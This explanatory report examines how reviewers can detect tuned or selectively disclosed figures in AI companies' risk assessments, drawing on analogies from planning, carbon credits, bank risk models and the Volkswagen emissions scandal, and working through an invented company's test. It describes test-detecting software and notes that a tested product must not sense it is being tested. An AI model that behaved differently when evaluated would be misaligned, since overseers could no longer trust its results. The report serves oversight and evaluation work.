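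The companies could have improved their reports a lot just by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and eight of those were fully met. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results, but it left out the human scores that the other two included.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether it was good by any other standard. Scores from human experts would have changed that impression considerably. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, their comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts answered a harder format than the model did.

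None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. No report included an example question, full details of how the company had elicited the model's best performance, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The lack of an example matters most for private tests. Anthropic's report covered a 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or planning and reasoning. A high score would mean much more if they required planning and reasoning.

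Publishing one example would reveal little to someone hoping to train a model on the answers, and a company could remove any dangerous details. Leaving out the result that would have changed the company's mind is harder to justify, because that detail is not hazardous and, without it, a company can interpret almost any result as acceptable after seeing the score.

### Why silence doesn't count as bad news

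In theory, companies might disclose unfavourable results without a rule requiring it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a seller will normally reveal relevant information if buyers know the seller has it and the seller can withhold it but can't lie about it.

Suppose many companies have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, where higher is safer. If none of them publishes its score, readers assume each has the average, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. Once those companies publish, the rest have an average of 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only companies with the lowest score have nothing to gain from publishing, so readers can assume that any company that doesn't publish has the lowest score.

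The argument fails if readers don't know whether the company ran the test. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, worked out the consequences in 1985. If only half of the companies have run the test and outsiders can't tell which, a silent company might be hiding a bad score or might have no score at all. Readers can't assume the worst without being unfair to companies with nothing to hide.

With evenly spread scores, the cut-off is now about 41. Companies that scored above it publish, and those that scored below it stay silent. About 71% of the silent companies never ran the test and would have scored 50 on average. The other 29% are hiding scores that average about 21. The average across both groups is about 41, so readers should assume that score for a silent company. A company that scored 5 is therefore better off saying nothing. If nine in ten companies had run the test, the cut-off would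 fall to 24, so companies would gain less from silence as testing became more common.

A missing result often has several possible innocent explanations. The company may not have run the test, may have run out of time before release, or may consider the details too dangerous to publish. Companies can also run the same test in many ways. Readers of the invented Larkfield system card had no reason to suspect a second test with a biologist, so they could not count the missing result against the company.

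Mistral was the only developer in Epoch's table that had not published a GPQA score, and its model scored by far the lowest. This fits the theory that developers withhold poor scores, but one case proves little, and Mistral's model was also older than most of the others. Anyone could run the test, so the score did not stay hidden for long.

For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to check a draft of the section on misalignment against internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the review called the section largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one part. It also criticised Anthropic for completely removing one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Readers still don't know what happened in the incident, but they know it was left out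 and can be more cautious as a result.

### Eleven months of missing filters

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not disclose a gap in the biological-weapons filters on its contractors' conversations because the company had not noticed it. The gap had existed for nine months when the company published the report. Anthropic later acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

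A setting intended only for internal use caused the gap. It stopped the filters from blocking conversations and turned off the log of those they would have flagged, so there were no warnings to review. The Next Web reports that the gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the firms, for example in red-teaming, where people try to make the model misbehave.

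Anthropic still had the conversations, so it used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The search produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

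This is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts, since staff read all of them, but less so about the roughly 378 from red-teaming. If 10% of those had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 4% chance of missing them all, and if 5% had been, the chance would have been over 20%. By Anthropic's account, an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job, which would have given them an excuse for asking dangerous questions. The whole review also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, which can't be inferred from the number of transcripts it flagged.

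Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the risk in practice, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning was that serious help with a biological weapon would require repeated conversations over several weeks. thezvi is less sure that a single conversation is harmless, because an attacker might be missing only one piece of knowledge.

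Even so, Anthropic's August report revised its rating of the risk in February from "very low", as published at the time, to "low". This change is separate from the increase in the misalignment rating, which used the same words. According to ai.rud.is, it applies to chemical and biological weapons of known types; the rating for novel weapons was already "low". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new wording as "low but not negligible". The size of the revision cannot be determined because Anthropic had not attached numbers to these labels.

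None of the outside checks described so far would have found the gap. Repeating a benchmark tests the model, not the filters on a contractor's platform, and a STREAM assessment covers only what the company has written about its tests. METR's (2026) review of the February report looked at the section on automated research. Even a very thorough attack on the filters would have shown only how well they worked when they were running, and an attacker hired by one of the contractors' employers would not have needed to defeat them.

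Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already dealt with another problem on the same platforms in April, when some contractors used a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, again without the biological filters. After an outsider tipped the company off, it closed the access within 90 minutes.

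Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when the report came out. Competitors may have checked and found no gaps, found some and not disclosed them, or never checked.

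## How do planning authorities and regulators in other fields detect favourable baselines?

Property developers, forest-carbon projects, banks and carmakers supply figures that other people use to judge them, and they gain when those figures look good. AI companies are in a similar position, but researchers in these older fields have had time to compare many of the figures with what actually happened.

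### Surveying a site before anyone builds on it

Before a planning authority approves a large development, it needs to know how much noise, pollution and traffic the development would add to existing conditions, which planners call the environmental baseline. The applicant normally chooses and pays the consultants who measure this baseline. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that this kind of arrangement can distort results.

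Suppose the cooling fans of a proposed data centre would produce 45 decibels at the nearest houses. Under the British standard for industrial noise, BS 4142, consultants subtract the background sound level from the level of the new noise. A difference of around 5 decibels suggests an adverse impact, and around 10 or more suggests a significant one. If the background on an ordinary night is 35 decibels, the fans exceed it by 10. If the consultants measure in a week when roadworks send lorries past the site, they might record a background of 42, which the fans would exceed by only 3. Every reading would be accurate, but the higher baseline would make the added noise look smaller, as a higher baseline also does in assessments of marginal risk.

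In England the planning authority can restrict such choices in advance. An applicant can ask it what the assessment should cover, and the two often agree where and when to take measurements. The applicant then submits an environmental statement prepared by competent experts. The authority consults the public and specialist bodies such as Natural England, and it can demand more information before it decides. A careful reviewer checks the dates, the weather, the season and the positions of the instruments. For example, a bat survey in January will find very few bats. The reviewer can also compare the results with earlier surveys nearby or ask the applicant to measure again.

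Requesting a second calculation greatly changed the pollution estimates for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico. The developers applied for a state air permit for the natural-gas fuel cells that would power it and supplied a computer model of the pollution. When staff at the New Mexico Environment Department requested new modelling, the predicted pollutant concentrations doubled, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports more cautiously that some of the estimates doubled. A lawyer for the department questioned whether the original assumptions were "a defensible and conservative approach".

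Opponents learned of this in October 2026, when the department published thousands of pages of case documents. One group asked the hearing officer to dismiss the application. KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that the next day Oracle announced design changes that would cut the plant's greenhouse gas emissions from about 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year, and credited the department's "hard technical questions". The cut doesn't show whether the first model was sound, because that model estimated the concentration of pollutants in the air, not yearly greenhouse gas emissions. There is no evidence that the developers picked their assumptions to get a low answer.

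The department then had to review the new design. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that in early November the department and the developers asked to cancel the December hearing, and that the department could not estimate how long the review would take. More than 4,000 people were already working on the site in October and the buildings were nearly finished, so a refusal would have cost far more than one before construction began.

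### When the reviewer accepts the figure

Reviewers sometimes accept a developer's assurances without checking them. The developer Greystoke said that its proposed data centre at Iver, west of London, would use little water and would not harm local electricity supplies. Largely because of these assurances, the council and the planning inspectorate agreed that the project needed no environmental impact assessment, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*. The government granted permission in July 2025. Two campaign groups went to court, and in January 2026 the government conceded that the permission should be quashed. It had skipped the assessment because of measures that the developer promised, but had not made all of them binding. Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review*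 adds that the application had followed the precedent of larger data centres nearby, so an earlier unchecked case had helped to justify this one.

At Elsham in Lincolnshire, the dispute was over what a data centre's emissions were compared with, not the emissions figure itself. The council's documents put the data centre's peak emissions from electricity at 1,004,478 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, which a council report called "not significant". According to Foxglove's *English council approves data centre*, the council apparently compared one year of the data centre's emissions with five years of the whole country's. Foxglove, one of the groups in the Iver case, warned the councillors about the mismatch, but they approved the project unanimously.

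The mismatch makes the data centre's share look five times too small. For example, the UK's legal limit for the five years from 2033 to 2037 is 965 million tonnes. The data centre's emissions in its peak year are about 0.1% of that limit, but about 0.5% of one year's portion. A council could perhaps call either share insignificant, since almost any single building is a small part of a national total. Using the whole country as the baseline did more to produce the reassuring conclusion than the arithmetical error did.

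Foxglove (2025) also compared developers' estimates with one another, and believed that some were too low by a factor of ten or even a hundred. For a 1,100-megawatt data centre at Cambois in Northumberland, the developer estimated emissions of 184,160 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At full power all year, the site would use about 9.6 billion kilowatt-hours, so the estimate implies about 19 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average for British electricity in 2024 was roughly 125 grams. The developer could defend the figure by assuming a much cleaner grid or a partly idle site, and a reviewer who did this calculation would know to ask which assumption the developer had made.

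A developer can also lower a reported total by leaving something out. Meta's permit for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana does not count emissions from the emergency diesel generators. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argues that including them would take the site over 100 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply, according to Business Report's *Sierra Club*. Meta replies that the generators are only for emergencies and that it complies with the rules. Better instruments would not resolve this dispute, because it is about what the total should include.

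### Railways with half the expected passengers

Another way to check a planning figure is to compare it with what later happens. The promoter of a railway forecasts passenger numbers and cost, and both forecasts depend on assumptions about population growth, fares and how many drivers will switch to rail. Modest optimism about each of these can add up to a much higher passenger forecast, and nobody can disprove any of it when the decision is made.

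Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (in)accurate are demand forecasts in public works projects?*, compared forecast with actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries, worth $59 billion in total. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, by an average of 106%. Road forecasts were often wrong too, with half of them off by more than 20%, but some were too high and others too low. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, gives the averages:

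| | Actual traffic compared with forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | −51.4% | 28.1 |
| Road | +9.5% | 44.3 |

Crikey's *Why do transport projects always run over cost estimates* (2013) reports from the same research that rail projects also cost 44.7% more than forecast on average. A line with both average errors would cost about three times as much per passenger as its promoter predicted.

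Nobody could have shown from a single rail forecast that its author had tuned it to look favourable, because any one line can fall short of its forecast for ordinary reasons. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation when the forecasts for many lines err in the same direction.

### Optimism or strategy?

Flyvbjerg thinks that promoters often bias their forecasts deliberately to get projects approved. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), he argues for this by ruling out other explanations. Purely technical errors should be too high in some forecasts and too low in others, but only the road traffic forecasts fit that pattern. Honest optimism should fade as forecasters learn from their mistakes, but forecasts had not improved over 30 years. Forecasters asked about the causes of their errors also don't name optimism as a main one. The remaining explanation is deliberate bias, which forecasters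 and managers discussed in two studies, one British and one American.

The argument from learning is weaker than it looks, because a railway may open ten years after the forecast, when the forecaster has changed jobs, so forecasters may get little feedback to learn from. People are also poor judges of their own optimism, so their failure to mention it proves little. The interviews are better evidence that some promoters deliberately skew their figures, but they can't show how much of the average error comes from this.

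Choosing projects by their forecasts can also favour forecasts that are too high, even without optimism or dishonesty. Suppose ten proposed lines would each carry 10 million passengers a year, and honest forecasts typically miss by 2 million in either direction. If the government builds the line with the highest forecast, that forecast will be about 13 million on average, or 30% too high. Publishing the best of many benchmark scores has the same effect. Selection probably explains only part of the rail record, because honest forecasts would typically have to miss by about 70% of the true figure for selection to produce an average error of 106%.

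Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting, which doesn't require settling the dispute. The planner finds a group of similar completed projects, works out how far each one missed its forecast, and uses the distribution of those errors to adjust the new forecast. Suppose that half of comparable railways overran their budgets by no more than 40%, and four-fifths by no more than 57%. A promoter who estimates £100 million should then budget £140 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £157 million for a four-in-five chance.

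In 2003, the British Treasury told planners to increase their cost estimates to correct for optimism. They were to start at the top of a set range and justify any reduction. The range is 3% to 44% for standard civil engineering and 6% to 66% for unusual projects.

Whether promoters underestimate costs out of optimism or on purpose matters more once they know about the correction. With a 40% increase, an optimist's £100 million forecast becomes £140 million, as intended. But a promoter who needs the final figure to be £100 million can submit £71 million, which the correction raises to about £100 million. Promoters can also argue for comparison with past projects that had small overruns, because this gives a smaller correction. An authority can limit both problems by choosing the comparison group itself and by continuing to compare new forecasts with results.

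### The forest that would have disappeared

A forest carbon credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that would have entered the atmosphere without the project. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. The number of credits depends on a subtraction:

forest saved = loss expected without the project − loss observed

Satellites can measure the observed loss, but the expected loss is a prediction of what would have happened without the project. For years the project's developer supplied that prediction, under rules set by a registry that certifies the credits.

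Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares of forest, and its developer predicts that 2,000 hectares would be lost each year without it. The actual loss is 500 hectares, so the developer claims to have saved 1,500. If similar forest without a project lost 0.7% a year, the right baseline was 700 hectares and the project saved 200. The developer could have reached 2,000 defensibly, for example by extrapolating from a decade of rapid clearing or from a district with more roads.

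West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, tested 26 projects in six countries. For each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose deforestation had closely matched the project site's before the project began. They then compared forest loss at the site and in the control afterwards. If the project had worked, the site should have lost less forest than the control.

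Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Eighteen projects had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues estimated that about 5.4 million of these (6%) corresponded to real reductions. *Forest carbon offsets are failing* (Jones and Lewis, 2023), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, also concluded that projects had overestimated their reductions.

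These results measure how wrong the baselines were but don't identify the cause. If a developer made an honest prediction and the government then cracked down on illegal clearing across the region, the baseline would still be too high, and the project would get credit for a reduction in clearing that the government caused.

Verra, the largest registry, disputed press reports, based on an earlier version of the study, that many credits were worthless. According to Third World Network, it questioned the method but accepted that some areas needed improvement. Its main objection was that synthetic controls can miss the local causes of deforestation. This objection is serious because a sensible conservationist would choose a forest about to come under unusual threat, and a control based on past deforestation would then understate what the project achieved. But a developer who only wants credits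 has an incentive to choose a remote forest that nobody plans to cut and predict heavy losses. For Verra's objection to explain most of the gap, nearly all the developers would have had to foresee local threats that did not show up in earlier deforestation.

Verra's chief executive stepped down in May 2023. In November, Verra published a new method under which it manages the setting of baselines itself. This takes the most easily adjusted figure away from the party with the most to gain from it. However, Verra charges fees on the credits it issues, so it still has some financial interest in how many it issues.

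### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks have to hold enough capital, meaning their shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The amount they need for their trading has depended on a figure that many banks calculate themselves, called value at risk (VaR). VaR is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $50 million, it should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Houben (2018) explains in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)* that regulators rely on the banks' own figures because the business is too complex for them to repeat the analysis.

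A bank with a lower value at risk (VaR) needs less capital, and it can lower its VaR in many acceptable ways. For example, if a crisis happened three years ago, a bank that calculates its VaR from only the past two years of prices will report less risk than if it had included the crisis. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on banks' modelling choices and found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the amount of past data and the holding period, which is how long the bank assumes it would keep its investments. Banks with little capital tended to choose the less conservative methods. Each of these choices may be permissible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many banks.

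Supervisors check VaR by backtesting, which means counting the days, called exceptions, on which the bank lost more than the VaR it reported. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which coordinates bank rules between countries, divided the results into three zones. Under the original rules, the supervisor applied a multiplier to the bank's VaR that rose with the number of exceptions, and the result determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The last two columns of the table show how often banks would land in each zone by chance, assuming exceptions are independent.

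| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Bank with accurate VaR | Bank with twice as many exceptions as it should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |

A bank that understates its risk enough to double its exceptions has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for the year. A stricter cut-off would catch more of these banks but would also penalise more banks that report honestly. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes the trade-off a bank faces, since under-reporting saves capital now but brings higher penalties later if the supervisor detects it.

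Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, looked for signs that banks deliberately under-report their risk. Exceptions can occur because markets turn more volatile than anyone predicted, because a bank's model is poor, or because the bank under-reports on purpose. Under-reporting is most valuable to a bank when it is short of capital, but volatile markets and poor models do not in themselves make it more tempting at those times. Begley and colleagues therefore tested whether a fall in a bank's equity capital led to more exceptions in the following quarter.

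Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2014) reported in their first draft that a fall of one standard deviation in equity capital tripled the number of exceptions, though the published abstract says only "substantially more". The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) says the banks' figures were least informative when accurate ones mattered most.

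Low capital and turbulent markets often occur together, so this pattern could partly reflect models that fail in a crisis. Begley and colleagues therefore also used a jump in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly but a bank's model would not be expected to get worse. The results supported a causal link. This evidence is about banks in general, and two exceptions in a quarter would not be enough for a supervisor to accuse a particular bank, because a bank with an accurate VaR would have two or more about 13% of the time.

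Supervisors also give different banks the same imaginary portfolio and ask each to calculate its risk. The investments are identical, so any differences in the results must come from the models and rules the banks apply. In an exercise the Basel Committee published in 2013, the highest capital figure for the most diversified portfolio was more than double the lowest. Supervisors' own decisions accounted for part of this gap. The European Banking Authority now runs a similar comparison every year, and a bank with an unusually low result can expect questions from its supervisor.

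The Basel Committee's newer, stricter standards require each trading desk to pass its own backtest. They also prevent a bank from using internal models to reduce its overall risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based, below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. This floor limits how much a bank can gain from tuning its models, even if nobody detects the tuning.

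### Taking the car out of the laboratory

Carmakers in the United States certified their cars with a laboratory test. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds, and instruments measured the exhaust. Because the schedule was public, engineers could adjust an engine to be cleanest under exactly those conditions. Volkswagen went further and illegally equipped its diesel cars with software that recognised the test and ran the full pollution controls only then.

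Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) of West Virginia University discovered the gap by driving three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work. The routes covered typical driving conditions in California, and one car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

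WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both met the standard in the laboratory of California's air regulator, so neither had broken down. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the instruments or diesel engines in general.

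The study was not designed to catch Volkswagen, and the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), says that "serendipity played a major role". The centre says it proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had its own programme for checking cars after sale, but it tested only a few dozen a year and had seen no sign of a problem.

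The 35-fold gap found in the road test did not prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested the repaired cars, found that emissions were still too high, and kept asking why. Volkswagen admitted to using software to cheat only in September 2015, when regulators used their power to withhold approval of its next year's diesels until it gave a proper explanation.

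Later that month the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests to look for such software. European officials were already developing their own road test, and organisations involved in that work supplied data for a study by ICCT (2014). The 15 diesel cars in the study emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides over 97 trips. Road tests became part of European approval from 2017. In a later review of cars from before the change, ICCT found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a reading above it indicates that illegal software is likely but does not prove it. Still, Volkswagen was probably not the only company whose cars performed much better in the laboratory than on the road.

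### What each method needs

Comparing forecasts with outcomes requires outcomes that arrive often and soon. A bank can compare its value-at-risk (VaR) estimates with a new result every trading day, but a railway forecast has no result for a decade, and a forecast of AI catastrophe may never have a usable one. Someone also has to keep the original forecast and its definitions so that the promoter can't reinterpret it later. If each forecaster has only a few results, the comparison can show the average bias of a group but not who is responsible for it.

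Matched comparison doesn't require waiting to see whether a prediction comes true, but it needs similar cases that the firm has not affected and data that the firm does not supply. West and colleagues had satellite records of forests that began years before each project. The comparison fails if the project changes the control. If loggers move from a protected forest to a neighbouring one used as the control, the control loses more trees and the project looks more successful than it was.

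A common test needs an authority that can require every firm to take it and can specify it closely enough that they all answer the same question. It identifies outliers well, but it misses an error that every bank shares, because their answers will agree. Banks that know supervisors question outliers also have a reason to move towards the average, whether or not it is right.

To test a product under conditions that the firm does not choose, regulators need access to the ordinary product as customers use it, and instruments that work outside the firm's laboratory. They also have to allow for normal variation between drives. The European road test at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Above all, the product must not be able to detect that it is being tested. A car that can detect rollers could also be programmed to detect a fixed road route, so testers have to keep changing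 the route.

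## What can a reviewer do to detect tuned figures in an AI risk assessment?

Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, has a new model and has again promised stronger safeguards if the model solves half the tasks in its laboratory-planning test. It reports that the model solved 22% of 200 tasks. Larkfield gave the model one attempt at each task, stopped it after 2 million tokens, and counted refusals as failures. The reported figures are all true, but the report mentions only the first of these three choices. How much of this a reviewer can discover depends mainly on the access Larkfield allows, so the checks below start with those that need only public documents.

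### Reading the published documents

A checklist helps a reviewer notice what a company has left out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides one, drawn from 25 earlier papers and refined after interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers who carried out the test, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The card's writers should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their results.

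Staufer and colleagues used the card to score 20 reports on advanced models, some by developers and some by outside organisations. For each item, a report scored 0 if it gave no information, 1 if it gave minimal information and 2 if it gave thorough information. The average score was 1.25 for what the testers tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection, payment and independence of the testers. None of the reports stated what changes would make its results out of date.

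Larkfield would lose points for leaving out its token limit, and a reviewer using the STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues would ask which safeguards were active during the test. The reviewer still wouldn't know whether the answers matter. A checklist catches this kind of omission, but not a false figure or a tuned one that the company describes in full. On an audit card, for example, a company gets full marks for the item on review if it admits that nobody reviewed its work and explains why.

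The reviewer can also compare the report with Larkfield's previous one. A year ago, Larkfield gave an older model four attempts at each task, left out the refusals, and reported 34%. Going by the headline figures, the new model is worse at planning laboratory work. But it beats the old model on public science tests, and Larkfield's sales page promotes it as the company's best research assistant so far. This contradiction suggests that the drop comes from the change of method, but it doesn't explain why Larkfield made the change. Comparing reports can also expose a dropped test or a moved threshold. It won't reveal a problem if a company has used the same weak settings every year, because the figures will be consistently too low.

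Many reviewers can't go much further. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products.

### Asking for other settings

If Larkfield is willing to cooperate, the reviewer can ask it to repeat the test with different settings, much as New Mexico's environment department asked for new pollution modelling. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends a systematic version called specification curve analysis, in which researchers list the plausible ways to do an analysis, try them, and check whether the conclusion holds. The study examined how the software around a model affects its safety, and the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

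Larkfield's three choices, with one alternative for each, give eight versions of its test. Refusals count as failures throughout.

| Attempts per task | Token limit | Safeguards | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | On | 22% |
| 4 | 2 million | On | 29% |
| 1 | 2 million | Off | 29% |
| 1 | 20 million | On | 36% |
| 4 | 2 million | Off | 39% |
| 4 | 20 million | On | 45% |
| 1 | 20 million | Off | 48% |
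| 4 | 20 million | Off | 60% |

The model crosses the threshold in only one of the eight versions. A reviewer who changed one setting at a time would never see a score above 36%, and changing any two would still not be enough to cross the threshold. The right verdict depends on which version matches the threat scenario, so it isn't settled by the fact that seven versions support Larkfield's. If the scenario is a well-funded group that can get round the safeguards and try again after a failure, the matching version is the one in the last row.

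This is the most direct check for tuning, because it measures how much Larkfield's choices affected the result. It can't show that the company made those choices to get a low score. It also misses any setting that nobody thought to vary, and the reviewer still has to trust Larkfield to report all eight results.

### Re-running the test and reading the logs

Reviewers can re-run Larkfield's test if they have the tasks, the harness and the same version of the model. Epoch did this kind of check when it re-ran a public science test. With Larkfield's settings, the reviewer gets 23%, which is close enough to the reported 22% for chance to explain the difference. That makes falsification very unlikely and rules out most calculation errors. But it also makes the tuned figure more convincing, because an outsider has confirmed it.

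Re-running a test also reproduces any fault built into it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Seven had flaws in the tasks and seven had flaws in the marking. One test simulates an airline's customer service and includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and reject. An agent that returned only empty answers passed 38% of the tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

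Faults in a test can also lower scores. In another test, a limit on how often agents could use a website stopped them from completing some tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves the tasks, to prove they are possible, and investigating odd results, such as an agent repeatedly failing easy tasks.

A reviewer can read the raw logs, the step-by-step records of what a model did, to find out why each attempt failed. In Larkfield's original run, the model solved 44 tasks, refused 50, ran out of tokens on 70, and gave answers marked wrong on 36. It therefore never finished the task in 120 of its 156 failures. In the other 36, the reviewer finds that the marking program rejected 12 correct plans because the model had written volumes in millilitres and the answer key used microlitres. Even under Larkfield's own rules, the score should have been 28% instead of 22%. The same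 honest error probably lowered every figure in the table, and the version that scored 48% needed four more correct answers to reach 50%.

Logs are also the best evidence of what a company left out, and sometimes of why. They may contain a second test that Larkfield left out of its report, or show that staff had already seen a higher score when they chose a single attempt. But a reviewer can read only the logs that exist and that the company hands over. For example, the setting that turned off Anthropic's filters for its contractors also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. Reading all the logs also takes a long time, since the eight versions of Larkfield's test involve up to 4,000 attempts.

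### Confirming an assessment or testing its conclusion

All these checks start from Larkfield's own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) classifies this kind of work as "confirmation", in which an assessor checks whether the company carried out its assessment properly and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The Forum contrasts this with "robustness", in which assessors test the same conclusion with their own methods.

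To confirm a result, an assessor can do more than replicate the test. In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether the test measures the right thing. For example, questions about pathogens might measure the ability to make a weapon, or only knowledge of microbiology. This review won't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the argument from the results to the verdict and looks for faults such as ignoring contrary data or treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But the company's documents describe how its safeguards should work, and Anthropic's missing filters show that safeguards may not work as described.

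The reviewer can run an independent test by writing 60 new planning tasks based on Larkfield's threat scenario and running the model on them without safeguards in a different harness. The model solves 63% of them. Larkfield had no influence over the tasks or the settings, so it can't have tuned this result. Larkfield can reply that the new tasks are easier than its own, and the reviewer needs scores on them from the older model or human biologists to answer that. Independent tests can also miss a danger. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality. An outsider may also have had too little time to elicit the model's full capabilities, so a low score from an outsider is less informative than a high one.

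The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, while those near or above one might also benefit from independent tests. This saves scarce experts' time, but the evidence that a model is far from a threshold often comes from the company. With a score of 22% and a threshold of 50%, Larkfield's model would qualify for targeted confirmation alone, and a reviewer who only re-ran the test would confirm the 22%.

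### Three false estimates

Access is of little use if reviewers don't notice wrong figures. SaferAI relies on experts to review its estimates of cyber risk, and it tested one of these experts. Murray and colleagues sent him a scenario for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, with twelve probabilities to review. They had altered three of the probabilities and rewritten the reasons for them to match. They warned him that the scenario might contain false values but gave no other details.

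| Step in the attack | Original estimate | Altered estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator-level control | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three, each time in the direction of the original estimate. Murray and colleagues concluded that their review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The result is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only half of such changes would still catch all three one time in eight. The warning may also have made him more suspicious than an ordinary reviewer would be. The paper leaves out his comments on the nine genuine estimates, so readers can't tell whether he objected to those too. A reviewer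 who objected to eight of the twelve estimates at random would include all three false ones about a quarter of the time.

Tuned figures would probably be harder to spot. The team had moved its estimates by 20 to 65 percentage points, yet he thought even the jump from 50% to 85% was only "probably a little high". He would presumably have accepted a change from 50% to 60%, since 60% was his own suggestion.

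Small changes like that multiply, as they do with test settings. If an attack needs twelve steps to succeed, raising the probability of each step by a twentieth, for example from 60% to 63%, makes the attack 1.8 times as likely. A reviewer might not object to any of the twelve figures.

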